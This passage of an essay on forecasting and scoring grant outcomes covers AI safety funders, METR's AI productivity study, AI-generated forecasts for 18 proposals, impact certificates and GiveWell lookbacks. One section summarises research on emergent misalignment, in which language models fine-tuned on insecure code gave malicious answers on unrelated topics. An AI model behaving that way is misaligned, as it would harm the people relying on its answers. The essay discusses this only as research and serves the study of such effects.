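The change in the first row loosens the criterion for success. The new plan mentions that users will be able to compare the results with existing methods, but success no longer depends on beating them. The change in the second row may not be a large reduction, because a benefit of £200 million a year that continued indefinitely would be worth £4 billion today at a discount rate of 5%.

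### A change of plan or a moved goalpost?

Sticking to a target can be foolish. In the earlier example of the deception detector, the foundation had said it wouldn't renew the grant unless the detector beat a simple baseline. If another lab released a much better detector for free after a year, the team would be right to stop and do something else. But if the detector lost to the baseline and the team then decided that a weaker baseline was fairer, it would be changing the target because the detector had missed it. The weaker baseline might be fairer, but the team would have had no reason to look for it if the detector had won.

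So it matters whether the people changing a target already know how they did on it. ARIA cancelled its round before choosing a team, so it had no bad results from that team to hide. Its main reason concerned events outside the project, which others can check. Dalrymple pointed out that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. ARIA kept the original plan on its website, where anyone can compare it with the new one. This looks much more like a justified change of plan than an attempt to avoid being judged against the original one.

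The case would be stronger if ARIA had published in 2024 what it expected of AI progress. Dalrymple says that every leading model of the past year was more capable than he had expected, but doesn't say what he had expected. People are poor at recalling their past expectations, as the students who forecast Nixon's trips showed, though his memory could be accurate. A stopping rule would have removed the doubt. For example, ARIA could have committed to cancelling the second group's funding if general-purpose models could already do a specified share of the work by the end of 2025.

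The new plan could also make later changes harder to judge. Ammann writes that the programme will regularly recalibrate "what counts as the new ambitious frontier." That is reasonable when AI is improving quickly, since a target that seemed ambitious in May 2026 could be trivial a year later. But if ARIA sets the frontier after seeing what its teams have achieved, the teams can hardly fail to reach it. ARIA could avoid this by setting each six-month target in advance and keeping the old targets visible.

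A log should record changes to a project even when they are justified. For example, ARIA's demonstration of specially trained AI didn't happen, and the log should list it as "not achieved, cancelled because general-purpose AI improved faster than expected."

Few other AI safety projects seem to have published targets that outsiders could check in this way. Training programmes for new researchers would be good candidates, because they run the same course repeatedly and know in advance what they want from it. Before a course with 20 participants, the organisers could write that they expect at least eight to be working full-time on AI safety a year later. If only four were, the organisers couldn't present the number of participants' blog posts as the main result. Setting targets for a research agenda is harder, but researchers could at least describe a finding that would make them abandon it.

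### Predicting what a study will find

Researchers can also collect predictions of a study's result, which helps to show how much the study added to what people already believed. The economists behind the prediction platform mentioned earlier argue for this in *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019). They point out that people often judge a new result by how surprising it is, although nobody has systematically recorded what experts thought beforehand. The Sloan Foundation (2019), which gave $405,322 to build and test the platform, similarly argues for measuring new knowledge against earlier forecasts.

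Researchers usually test whether an effect differs from zero. *Predict science to improve science* suggests also testing whether it differs from the average expert prediction. For example, experts might expect a safety training method to cut harmful answers by 30%. If a study finds no effect, a journal might reject it as a failure, even though the result shows that the experts were wrong about a method they might otherwise have recommended. A 30% cut would be statistically significant but would roughly match what the experts already expected.

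METR used such predictions in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 experienced programmers who worked on large, mature software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. The study ran from February to June 2025, and most of the programmers used the Cursor editor with the Claude models of the time.

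| | Change in time taken when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The forecasts make the study much more informative. METR's confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which only just excludes zero. But even the bottom of that interval is 26 percentage points from what the programmers expected and about 40 from what the experts expected. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic about this setting than that AI slowed people down, and it would have been worth publishing even if it had found no effect.

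The programmers' predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about the difference that AI made, which they could never observe directly because they did each task only once. Similarly, a grantmaker could be good at predicting whether a team will publish its paper on time but bad at predicting whether the grant makes any difference to that.

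After doing the work, the programmers still mistakenly believed AI had made them about 20% faster. If METR had asked them to score their own forecast of a 24% speedup, they would have marked it as nearly right. Projects that end by asking participants how much they benefited rely on the same kind of judgement, so they could meet a target like "participants report being 20% more productive" even if the participants had become slower.

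The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects very well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising, and later evidence supports that warning. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

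The true speedup was probably larger than that. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR concluded that AI was likely helping programmers more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

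The experts' original forecasts were still wrong, even if programmers later got the speedup the experts had in mind. The forecasts were about the result of one experiment with the tools available in early 2025. This timing matters to anyone funding work on AI, where a forecast can fail because it was a year too early.

The experiment also got harder to run as AI improved, because the people who gained the most were the least willing to work without it. METR is now redesigning it and trying other methods. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more value they were creating with AI, which didn't require anyone to work without it. But the programmers in METR's experiment had misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points, so self-reported gains need some other check.

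### When a result surprises everyone

Experts also failed to expect one of the best-known recent findings in AI safety. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained finished language models on examples of insecure code. The models became misaligned on questions unrelated to code, and sometimes gave malicious answers to open-ended questions about power or society. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

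Before the finding was announced, AI safety researchers rated how surprising various experimental results would be, with the real results mixed in among others that were merely plausible. They rated the real ones as highly surprising. The survey was a good defence against hindsight bias, and mixing in other results made it harder for respondents to guess which answer the surveyors wanted.

A rating of surprise is less useful than a probability because nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. The survey could have asked for the probability that at least 5% of a model's answers to a fixed list of questions would be misaligned. Those forecasts could have shown which researchers best understood how training affects models.

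Surprise also isn't evidence that a result is true. Suppose experts give an effect a 5% chance of being real, and a study would detect the effect 80% of the time if it's real and report it 5% of the time if it isn't. If the study finds the effect, the chance that it's real is only about 46%. If experts had given the effect a 60% chance, the same finding would raise that to 96%. A second, independent study that also found the unlikely effect would raise its chance from 46% to about 93%, so surprising results need replication much more than expected ones do.

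Researchers have since reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises. It appeared in three families of models, and training a very small add-on to a model was enough to cause it. The finding also looks less mysterious now that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, have found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

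These later studies are much better evidence of the finding's value than the survey is. They show that the finding is real and that other researchers could build on it, which the ratings could not show. Even a result that surprises every expert may concern a problem that never occurs outside the laboratory.

Unsurprising results can be valuable too. If 90% of experts expect a method for monitoring AI systems to work, a careful study confirming that it does will surprise few of them, but a company might need that study before relying on the method. If the other 10% are right, the study could prevent a serious accident. A funder that rewarded grantees for surprising experts would have little reason to pay for such a study.

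## Can outsiders, markets or AI models make the forecasts instead?

The experts who forecast METR's result had no part in running the study, whereas a grantmaker who forecasts a grant has usually recommended it and often scores the forecast too. Grantmakers also have little time. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* describes everyone in the job as "extremely busy." Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, expects billions of dollars to reach AI safety soon and thinks the field has too few grantmakers to spend the money well. Outsiders have less reason to overstate a grant's prospects, and an AI model can now forecast a grant's outcome for about a dollar.

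### FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 proposals

FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting system, used it in the summer of 2026 to forecast the outcomes of AI safety proposals. According to its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, AI agents searched fundraising sites in late July and found about two dozen proposals. The final list had 18, with requests totaling about $15.8 million. For each one, the system estimated the chance of a chosen outcome if a donor gave none, part or all of the money. It ran an average of 78 searches per proposal, and the 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

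FutureSearch thought donors would care more about what a project achieved than about whether the team delivered what it promised. Since impact is hard to measure, FutureSearch forecast uptake instead. It asked whether, by 31 December 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work.

The campaign group ControlAI would need 250 sitting parliamentarians from the European Parliament or the G7 countries other than the US to be listed by name on its public statements. Transluce, which builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, would need two leading AI companies or government safety institutes to document that they had used its tools in official model evaluations. The use would have to take place after 1 August 2026.

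| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Request | No donation | Full donation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians support its statements | $1M | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Evitable | Two politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49M | 57% | 83% | 26 |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups use or cite new research | $820k | 37% | 59% | 22 |
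| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its memo | $370k | 41% | 62% | 21 |
| Palisade Research | Two US hearings or government publications cite new findings | $1.13M | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| AI Digest | Three citations in government, national media or policy processes | $682k | 47% | 65% | 18 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on new research | $400k | 38% | 55% | 17 |
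| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its work on proving how a model was trained | $2.47M | 11% | 27% | 16 |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Outside safety groups adopt two results of its residencies | $503k | 16% | 29% | 13 |
| Thane Ruthenis | A recognised safety group adopts new research | $200k | 21% | 34% | 13 |
| Abram Demski | Two safety groups adopt his research | $144k | 22% | 33% | 11 |
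| Transluce | Two labs or institutes document using its tools | $1.96M | 21% | 31% | 10 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two results | $50k | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on new research | $2.9M | 12% | 21% | 9 |
| AI Futures Project | Two official government settings use new materials | $456k | 43% | 52% | 9 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450k | 7% | 15% | 8 |
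| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589k | 46% | 49% | 3 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171k | 78% | 81% | 3 |

FutureSearch left out proposals that didn't suit its question, such as Mox, a community space, and Doom Debates, which tries to raise awareness of AI risk. A donor who relied on these forecasts would learn nothing about some types of work.

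The table's order is a poor guide to where to give, because it ignores cost. AI Safety Camp is thirteenth by gain, but its 10 points cost only $50,000, which is 20 points per $100,000, compared with about 3 for ControlAI. Ranking by points per dollar wouldn't be enough either, because two adopted camp projects aren't worth the same as 250 politicians' signatures.

The probabilities also depend heavily on how the questions are worded, so a low probability may be due to a strict question rather than a weak project. In its published rationales, FutureSearch notes that many labs and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, which wouldn't count. Citations of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known report, wouldn't count either, because it came out before the cut-off date.

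Some of the facts behind the forecasts may be more useful than the numbers. Timaeus gains only 3 points because its proposal dated from mid-2024 and it had since merged into a large new non-profit. A donor would want to know that before giving it $589,000.

FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, with the same background and instructions. Claude put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters. FutureSearch's system had checked the names and found that only 120 to 130 qualified. For GPAI Policy Lab, Claude gave 28% and FutureSearch gave 11%, but here Claude had found favourable evidence that FutureSearch missed, including that the lab's chief executive sits on an EU scientific panel. This 17-point difference is larger than the 16 points that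 $2.47 million is supposed to add.

A project could reach its target early, but nobody can mark one as missed until the end of 2028. Even then, the results will be weak evidence about the gains from donations. If the forecasts are right, about six of the 18 projects should succeed with no donations and 8.5 if all get full donations, but luck alone could easily move the total by two in either direction.

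### Only one branch happens

A pair of conditional forecasts shows what a funder expects its money to change. Suppose a forecaster gives a project a 30% chance of success with a grant and 22% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. If the funder makes the grant, it can score the 30% but not the 22%, because it never sees how the project would have gone without the money. A colleague who forecast 30% and 2% would get the same score despite claiming a gain of 28 points.

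Comparing many funded projects with many unfunded ones doesn't solve this, because funders try to pick the better projects. In an invented example, half of the applicants are strong teams and half are weak.

| | Success with a grant | Success without one | Share that get a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong teams | 40% | 32% | 80% |
| Weak teams | 20% | 12% | 20% |

A grant raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points for either kind of team. But most of the funded teams are strong, so 36% of them succeed, compared with 16% of the unfunded teams. A funder that compared the two groups would conclude that its grants add 20 points. A funder that specialises in projects nobody else will support could make the opposite error, because its grantees might do worse than the applicants it turned down.

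Forecasters can make the same mistake before the decision. Someone who hears "if this project gets funded" may infer that a careful funder liked the team and raise the probability. FutureSearch told both AI systems to estimate what the donation itself would cause, because it had found that agents otherwise tend to reason this way. Prediction markets can't rely on such an instruction. If traders know how the funder chooses but can't tell strong teams from weak ones, they should price success at 36% if there is a grant and 16% if there isn't. Both prices would be accurate, but the funder would be wrong to treat the gap as the effect of its money.

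Random funding would fix this for some grants. A funder could approve the clearly good applications, reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots among those near the threshold, where it is unsure anyway. The winners and losers of the draw would be alike on average except for the grant. The funder could score its forecasts of success with a grant on the winners and its forecasts of success without one on the losers. It could also compare the difference in success rates between the two groups with the difference it had forecast.

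To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22% to 30%, a funder would need about 470 projects in each group. The Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 grants in its entire existence. Detecting an effect as large as the one FutureSearch forecast for ControlAI would take only about 40 projects in each group, but the funder would need that many grants with such large effects. The funder would also have to find out what happened to the projects that lost out, and the result would apply only to borderline projects.

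### Track records and regranting budgets

Other schemes leave the judgement to people but give more influence to those whose judgement proves good. Brooks leads development of grantmaking.ai, a public database where anyone can comment on AI safety proposals. Brooks hopes that people who write good reviews there will build a visible track record and become regrantors, who decide how to give away someone else's money.

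The site's first round opened in June 2026 with $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks set aside $100,000 of this as regranting budgets for the top commenters (*$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, 2026). Since the money came out of the same round, the organisers presumably had to choose the top commenters before any grant had produced results. That would reward comments that looked good at the time, which is a weaker test than whether they turned out to be right.

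The round could still produce evidence for a better test, because Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* requires grantees to post public updates every quarter, which someone could later compare with the reviewers' comments. But under the published terms, reviewers aren't asked for probabilities, and they could see one another's scores. If they influenced each other, several matching reviews may reflect only one person's judgement. A reader suggested collecting first impressions privately, to stop people anchoring on early comments or famous names. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for this round. Brooks also lists gaming and popularity contests among the risks. No results from the round seem to be public yet.

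Manifund, which handles the payments for grantmaking.ai, has run its own regranting programme since 2023. *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) favours a feedback loop in which people who make good calls get more money to give away. Its evidence of good calls is mostly a list of successful early grants, and it credits four people with backing Timaeus. One success therefore counts towards four track records, and without a list of each person's failures it is hard to tell skill from luck.

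Manifund publishes regrantors' reasons, but these can be as hard to score as the Long-Term Future Fund's. When Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, he wrote that hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart had done it very well.

### Betting on the next panel

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) formally rewards good judgement. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 "speculators" with a combined budget of around $20 million, all from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Each can approve a grant in as little as a week. A panel later assesses the same organisation in SFF's regular round, and the speculator's budget for future grants grows or shrinks according to how much the panel values the grant.

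In the Fund's example, a speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. The panel members then enter values for the money going to each organisation. Software combines these values on a scale where the most valuable dollar in the round is worth $1, and Alice's grant is valued at $33,000. Tallinn decides the total to add back to the speculators' budgets. In the example, it is three times the total value of their grants on this scale, so Alice gets $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If she also sits on the panel, the software ignores her ratings.

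Whether Alice's budget can grow depends on the multiplier. When it is 3, her budget grows if the panel values her $50,000 grant at more than about $16,700. If it were 1, even a grant valued at the full $50,000 would only restore her original budget, because the panel can't value a grant at more than its amount.

Alice gets feedback without waiting years for a research project to finish, but that feedback is about how well she predicted the panel. The Fund says that if she wants a bigger budget, her best strategy is to make grants that the next round will value highly. If she and the panel share a mistaken view of what reduces danger, her budget will grow anyway.

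The panel has mostly agreed with the speculators. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, speculators had already paid out $6.15 million that the panel then recommended, plus $0.59 million beyond its recommendations, or about 9% of the total they paid. The fund reported an excess of $2.51 million in a 2023 round, but that figure includes a separate grant from Tallinn to MIT.

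These totals don't cover good projects that every speculator turned down. This is a serious gap, because applicants now need a speculation grant to be sure the panel will consider them.

### Impact certificates

With an impact certificate, a project's founder sells shares in the project's future impact to investors, whose money pays for the work. Later, a funder judges what the project achieved and buys the shares at that value. Investors who picked well make a profit, so the funder can in theory leave the forecasting to them.

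Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran the first such round on Manifund in 2023, with projects about forecasting. According to his *Impact market mini grants results*, investors backed 18 projects and five judges valued them about six months later. One investor paid $300 for all the shares in a series of rationality workshops at the University of Maryland. The organiser expected about ten students but got 60, and the judges valued the project at $7,500.

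By the judges' median values, that was the only project to make its investors a profit. Alexander and Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen then raised the payments for two others they especially liked, which brought the number of profitable projects to three. In total, investors had spent $33,220 on projects the judges valued at between $21,125 and $31,125. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

The investors had put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising markets on the betting site Polymarket, and the judges struggled to see what this added. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style display of forecasts. Its founder built it anyway, and Alexander later valued it at $6,000. Investors had reason to stay away, since the founder had valued it at $20,000, but an ordinary grant could have covered its costs.

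Even a perfectly informed price would be hard to use as a forecast. Someone who pays $1,000 for a project might be sure that it will be worth $1,000, or might see a 10% chance that it will be worth $10,000.

The judges also had trouble valuing projects. One project was unfinished, so they had to predict how it would turn out, which certificates were meant to make unnecessary. One judge recommended paying $50,000 for it, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander offered to value it again, at up to $10,000, once it was complete. Chen, who was also a judge, wrote in *Austin's Scores* that much of the work was checking whether people had delivered what they promised. Chen admitted to being swayed by how much money and time had gone into a project, and thought any of the values could be off by a factor of two. On one project, Chen was an investor, a judge and a funder.

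*Manifund Q1 retro learnings from impact certs* (2024) covers three later rounds. In the largest, Alexander first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, then let projects without a grant sell certificates. Twelve of these raised about $50,000 in total. Because Alexander had already funded the obvious candidates, this was a hard test of the investors' skill.

In a round for projects that helped the prediction site Manifold, the best projects had received no money from investors, so a simple prize would have worked as well. Manifund also tried automated trading in that round, but people who didn't already own shares couldn't bet against a project, and the prices were too high. The third round, an essay contest, attracted no investors. Manifund concluded that it hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

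For the largest round, *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* lists five funders that agreed to reward successful projects a year later, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. None of the five seems to have published what it paid.

In *What happened to impact markets* (2026), Chen writes that the plan to prove the idea with small trials "didn't pan out," because it wasn't worth the complication at that size. This seems right, since few people will spend a day researching a project when they have $500 at stake. These rounds are therefore weak evidence of what well-paid investors could do. Chen still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate giving on a large scale, but nobody has tried one that large. Nobody signed up when Chen offered a session on their future at a conference in 2026.

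### Public questions on Metaculus

A funder can also ask the public. In 2024 GiveWell began posting questions about its research and grants on Metaculus. Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for insightful comments on some of the questions. GiveWell was impressed with the results. It said the commenters brought in types of information it hadn't seen before and criticised both its approach and how clearly it had explained itself.

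The prizes were for the comments rather than for accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the public can forecast grants better than GiveWell's staff. GiveWell's grants are also unusually well documented, and mostly concern health programmes that outsiders can read about. An AI safety funder would find it harder to publish questions such as whether a small team will lose its lead researcher, and outsiders would have little information for answering them.

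### How well AI models forecast

AI models have improved quickly as forecasters. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a 2023 study found that GPT-4 did not do significantly better than forecasting 50% every time. A year later, the combined forecasts of 12 models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a 925-person crowd. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions, leading models of that period had a Brier score of about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast and 0.136 when they couldn't. The general public scored about 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096.

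*AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions. That result is a year old, and a commenter in Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, calls AIs "now superhuman at forecasting" and suggests simply asking them for the odds of a crash in Anthropic's value.

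Skill at forecasting public questions may not carry over to grants. An obscure proposal has no market price or crowd forecast for a model to draw on, and much of the important evidence is private, such as whether the team gets along. Claude's forecast for ControlAI shows that a grantee's own figures can mislead a model. FutureSearch says its system has beaten all the leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but nobody seems to have published scores for AI forecasts of AI safety grants.

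A funder could get those scores cheaply by having an AI model answer the same questions as its investigators on the same day. At FutureSearch's price of about $1 per forecast, doing this for all 2,850 forecasts in Open Philanthropy's 2022 log would have cost about $3,000. The funder would have to use new grants, because a model could look up how the old ones turned out. The investigators should write down their forecasts before seeing the model's. Otherwise they may copy them, and the funder won't find out whose forecasts would have been more accurate.

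## What do the records fail to capture?

A funder can only score forecasts of events that someone thought to write down and that someone can later check. Much of the best evidence about what such forecasts miss comes from GiveWell, which began publishing lookbacks (reviews that compare a grant's results with what the funder expected) in 2025. All of them concern global health, where results are far easier to measure than in AI safety.

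### Meeting every target

GiveWell's 2022 grant for chlorine dispensers met its targets, but far fewer people than expected put the chlorine in their water. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant, the charity Evidence Action was running 52,758 dispensers by the end of 2023, or 103% of the number projected, and had spent 8% less than planned. Someone who saw only a log of those milestones would have thought the grant had gone almost perfectly.

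Forecasts about a grant can score badly even when the grant does better than expected. This happened with New Incentives, a charity that gives parents in northern Nigeria small sums of money for having their children vaccinated. GiveWell published 21 forecasts about the programme, dated from January 2022 to January 2024, on topics such as vaccine shortages and expansion into new states. It counted eight of them as accurate. Their Brier score works out at 0.30, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. GiveWell now thinks that its first grant to the programme, about $17 million in 2020, was roughly twice as cost-effective as it expected, mainly because the programme cost about $18 per child instead of the expected $38. None of the 21 forecasts was about the cost per child or the number of children enrolled.

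The comparison is loose because the forecasts came with later grants, but the omission isn't surprising. Muehlhauser wrote in 2019 that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts were imprecise because it was nearly impossible, or far too much work, to state precisely the factors that mattered most to a grant decision. The forecasts recorded in a checkable form therefore probably cover the less important part of the case for a grant.

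If a grant can only be valuable when the team reaches a certain milestone, then:

chance of value = chance of milestone × chance of value if the team reaches it

Suppose two grantmakers both give an AI safety team an 80% chance of releasing its tool. One thinks a released tool has a 30% chance of making any AI system safer, and the other thinks 5%. Their overall estimates of the chance that the project makes a system safer are 24% and 4%, but if the log contains only their release forecasts, they get the same score.

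Milestones are still worth recording, because a missed one is usually bad news. For example, a dispenser can't clean any water if nobody installs it. GiveWell (2026) came to a similar view after looking back at grants to five programmes that advise governments on health. It doesn't plan to put much weight on the share of milestones a grantee meets, since a project can change for the better, but it does plan to record its expectations more consistently. In one old write-up, GiveWell expected a charity to help train health workers in Liberia but didn't say how many or by when.

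### What would have happened anyway

Most logs don't record counterfactual impact, the difference that the grant made. In 2021 GiveWell funded Helen Keller Intl to expand its vitamin A programme for young children into more Nigerian states. According to GiveWell, the charity delivered about 11 million supplements in the first two years, as expected. GiveWell had assumed, as a rough guess for every country, that only 5% of children would get supplements without the charity's help. It now thinks the figure in these states was about 45%. By that estimate, the programme made the difference for about 55 of every 100 children who got supplements, rather than the 95 GiveWell had assumed.

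GiveWell recorded no forecasts with that grant. A forecast of the number of supplements would have scored well without revealing the mistake.

A funder never sees how a funded project would have gone without its money, but it can choose a comparison in advance. GiveWell funded Results for Development to help Tanzania's government keep health facilities stocked with amoxicillin tablets for children with pneumonia. It also had surveyors check the stocks of other medicines, to get an idea of what would have happened without the grant. In the survey figures, the grant's apparent effect depends heavily on which medicine is used as the comparison. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) calls it a mistake not to have decided beforehand which one was best.

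| Medicine | Facilities with stock, May 2020 | March 2022 | Change (points) | Apparent gain for amoxicillin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin tablets | 80% | 90% | +10 | |
| Zinc and rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | −10 | +20 |
| Benzylpenicillin | 84% | 90% | +6 | +4 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 | −4 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 | −27 |

Results for Development pointed to zinc and rehydration salts as the comparison, because outside funding for them had ended with the same UNICEF contract that had supplied the amoxicillin. That reason is sensible, but the comparison is also the most flattering one. Amoxicillin stocks rose from 48% in 2017, and most of that rise came before the surveys covered the four other medicines. The 20-point gain would be much more convincing if GiveWell had named the salts as the comparison in 2016.

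AI safety funders could do the same for some grants. Before paying for an AI safety course at one university, a funder could name three similar universities without one and plan to count how many graduates of all four enter the field. Comparisons are harder to think of for a new research agenda or a campaign for a particular law.

### Harms and benefits that nobody listed

A forecast about how well a programme will start does not cover the damage from stopping it. Helen Keller Intl left two Nigerian states within about 18 months of arriving, after GiveWell's estimates for individual states came out low. The charity told GiveWell that the state governments were unhappy, and that the share of children getting supplements fell from over 80% to around 60%. The states may still have ended up better off, because coverage in one of them had been below 30% before the charity came.

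Grants can also have benefits that the records didn't list. When GiveWell's staff visited Tanzania, a government official told them that Results for Development had also helped the ministry forecast its need for bed nets and HIV drugs, which nobody had planned. Some surprises are hard to classify as good or bad. GiveWell still isn't sure whether the World Food Programme's takeover of medicine distribution in Liberia helped or hurt its grant there.

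This gap is probably worse in AI safety. Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI think it sped up the danger it was meant to reduce, and a log of hires and papers wouldn't show that. Open Philanthropy's staff also rarely forecast bad outcomes. A funder could require at least one such forecast per grant, for example "a 20% chance that an AI company uses this work to make a more capable model within three years." These forecasts cover only the harms people can imagine, so the log also needs a space where staff can record surprises when they resolve the forecasts.

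Staff can then ask which surprises they should have expected. In the June 2026 webinar, Adam Salisbury of GiveWell described the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted the Tanzanian grant, as an unpredictable shock, but thought GiveWell should have foreseen that a presidential election would delay the introduction of a malaria vaccine in Kenya. Hindsight bias makes such judgments risky, but the one about Kenya is fairly safe because elections are scheduled in advance.

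### When a few grants matter most

Funders such as the Transformative AI Fund count on a few big successes. Suppose one of them makes 50 grants, and that everyone eventually agrees on which were big successes. If each grant has the same chance *p* of being one, and the grants don't affect each other, the chance of exactly *k* successes is:

P(*k*) = C(50, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(50 − *k*)

Here C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* grants out of 50. With 50 grants, a funder whose true success rate is 5% should expect two or three successes, but will get four or more about 24% of the time. A funder with a 10% rate should expect five, but will get three or fewer about 25% of the time. Anyone who treats four or more successes as the mark of a good funder will therefore misjudge either one about a quarter of the time. If a donor starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely,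 seeing exactly four successes should raise the probability of the 10% rate only from 50% to 57%.

Brier scores don't help much either. If the true success rate is 10%, someone who forecasts 10% for every grant has an expected score of 0.0900, and someone who forecasts 5% has an expected score of 0.0925. Over 50 grants, luck would obscure that difference, even though the second forecaster predicts half as many successes as the true rate implies.

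More grants would help. With about 300, a funder could tell a 5% rate of big successes from a 10% rate, with about a one in twenty chance of error in either direction. The Long-Term Future Fund's roughly 820 grants would have been more than enough if anyone had defined a big success and counted them. Smaller funders could pool their logs under a shared definition. The pooled rate would show whether this style of funding works, but it would be weak evidence about any one grantmaker. It would also be less certain than the number of grants suggests, because AI safety projects often depend on the same assumptions. If 40 grants support one approach and it turns out to be useless, their failures are closer to one independent result than to 40.

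### Results that are decades away

Long-range forecasts can be hard to score because their terms are vague. Muehlhauser found one from 1964 that said automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count, or one that beat people at chess. If someone forecasts today that AI systems will be "aligned" by 2045, whoever scores the forecast will likewise have to decide what "aligned" meant.

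Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score. A forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it covered only people aged 15 and over, and the two sources differed substantially anyway. Few of the old forecasters said how confident they were. There was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, so nobody could tell which ones were hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

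Philip Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but as of 2019 it offered little evidence about forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project covered one to six months. In an earlier project, he asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005.

A funder starting now can do better than the forecasters of the 1960s by writing down a probability, naming a source to score it against and saying what to use if that source disappears. It can also record a baseline on the same day, which Muehlhauser suggests getting by extending the existing trend in a straight line or polling some broadly educated people. A forecast for 2046 would then be possible to score, but too late to improve the grants of 2030, which is why funders look for something they can measure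 sooner.

### Forecasting the impact itself

A funder could skip the milestones and forecast the outcome it cares about. GiveWell comes close. It estimates how many deaths a grant will prevent, then estimates the number again in a "lookback" a few years later. These are the results of five lookbacks, including figures from its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*.

| Grant | Expected | Later estimate | Main reason for the difference |
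|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, first grant | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | Lower cost per child |
| Helen Keller Intl in Nigeria, first two years | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | Less vitamin A deficiency, and more children who would have had supplements anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers, 2022 and 2023 | 2,300 deaths averted | 1,900, as of September 2025 | Fewer users |
| Malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | Child deaths cut by about 25% | About 25% | |
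| Amoxicillin in Tanzania | 5 times as good as giving people cash | 9 times, with a likely range of 2 to 13 | Larger rise in stocks than modelled, though very uncertain |

The later numbers look like results, but they are also estimates. Nobody can count the children who would have died, so GiveWell has to calculate the number. Its original estimate for New Incentives can be roughly reconstructed like this:

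deaths averted = children enrolled × share who would otherwise miss the vaccines × risk of death if unvaccinated × share of those deaths that vaccines prevent

440,000 × 33% × 4.4% × 57% ≈ 3,600

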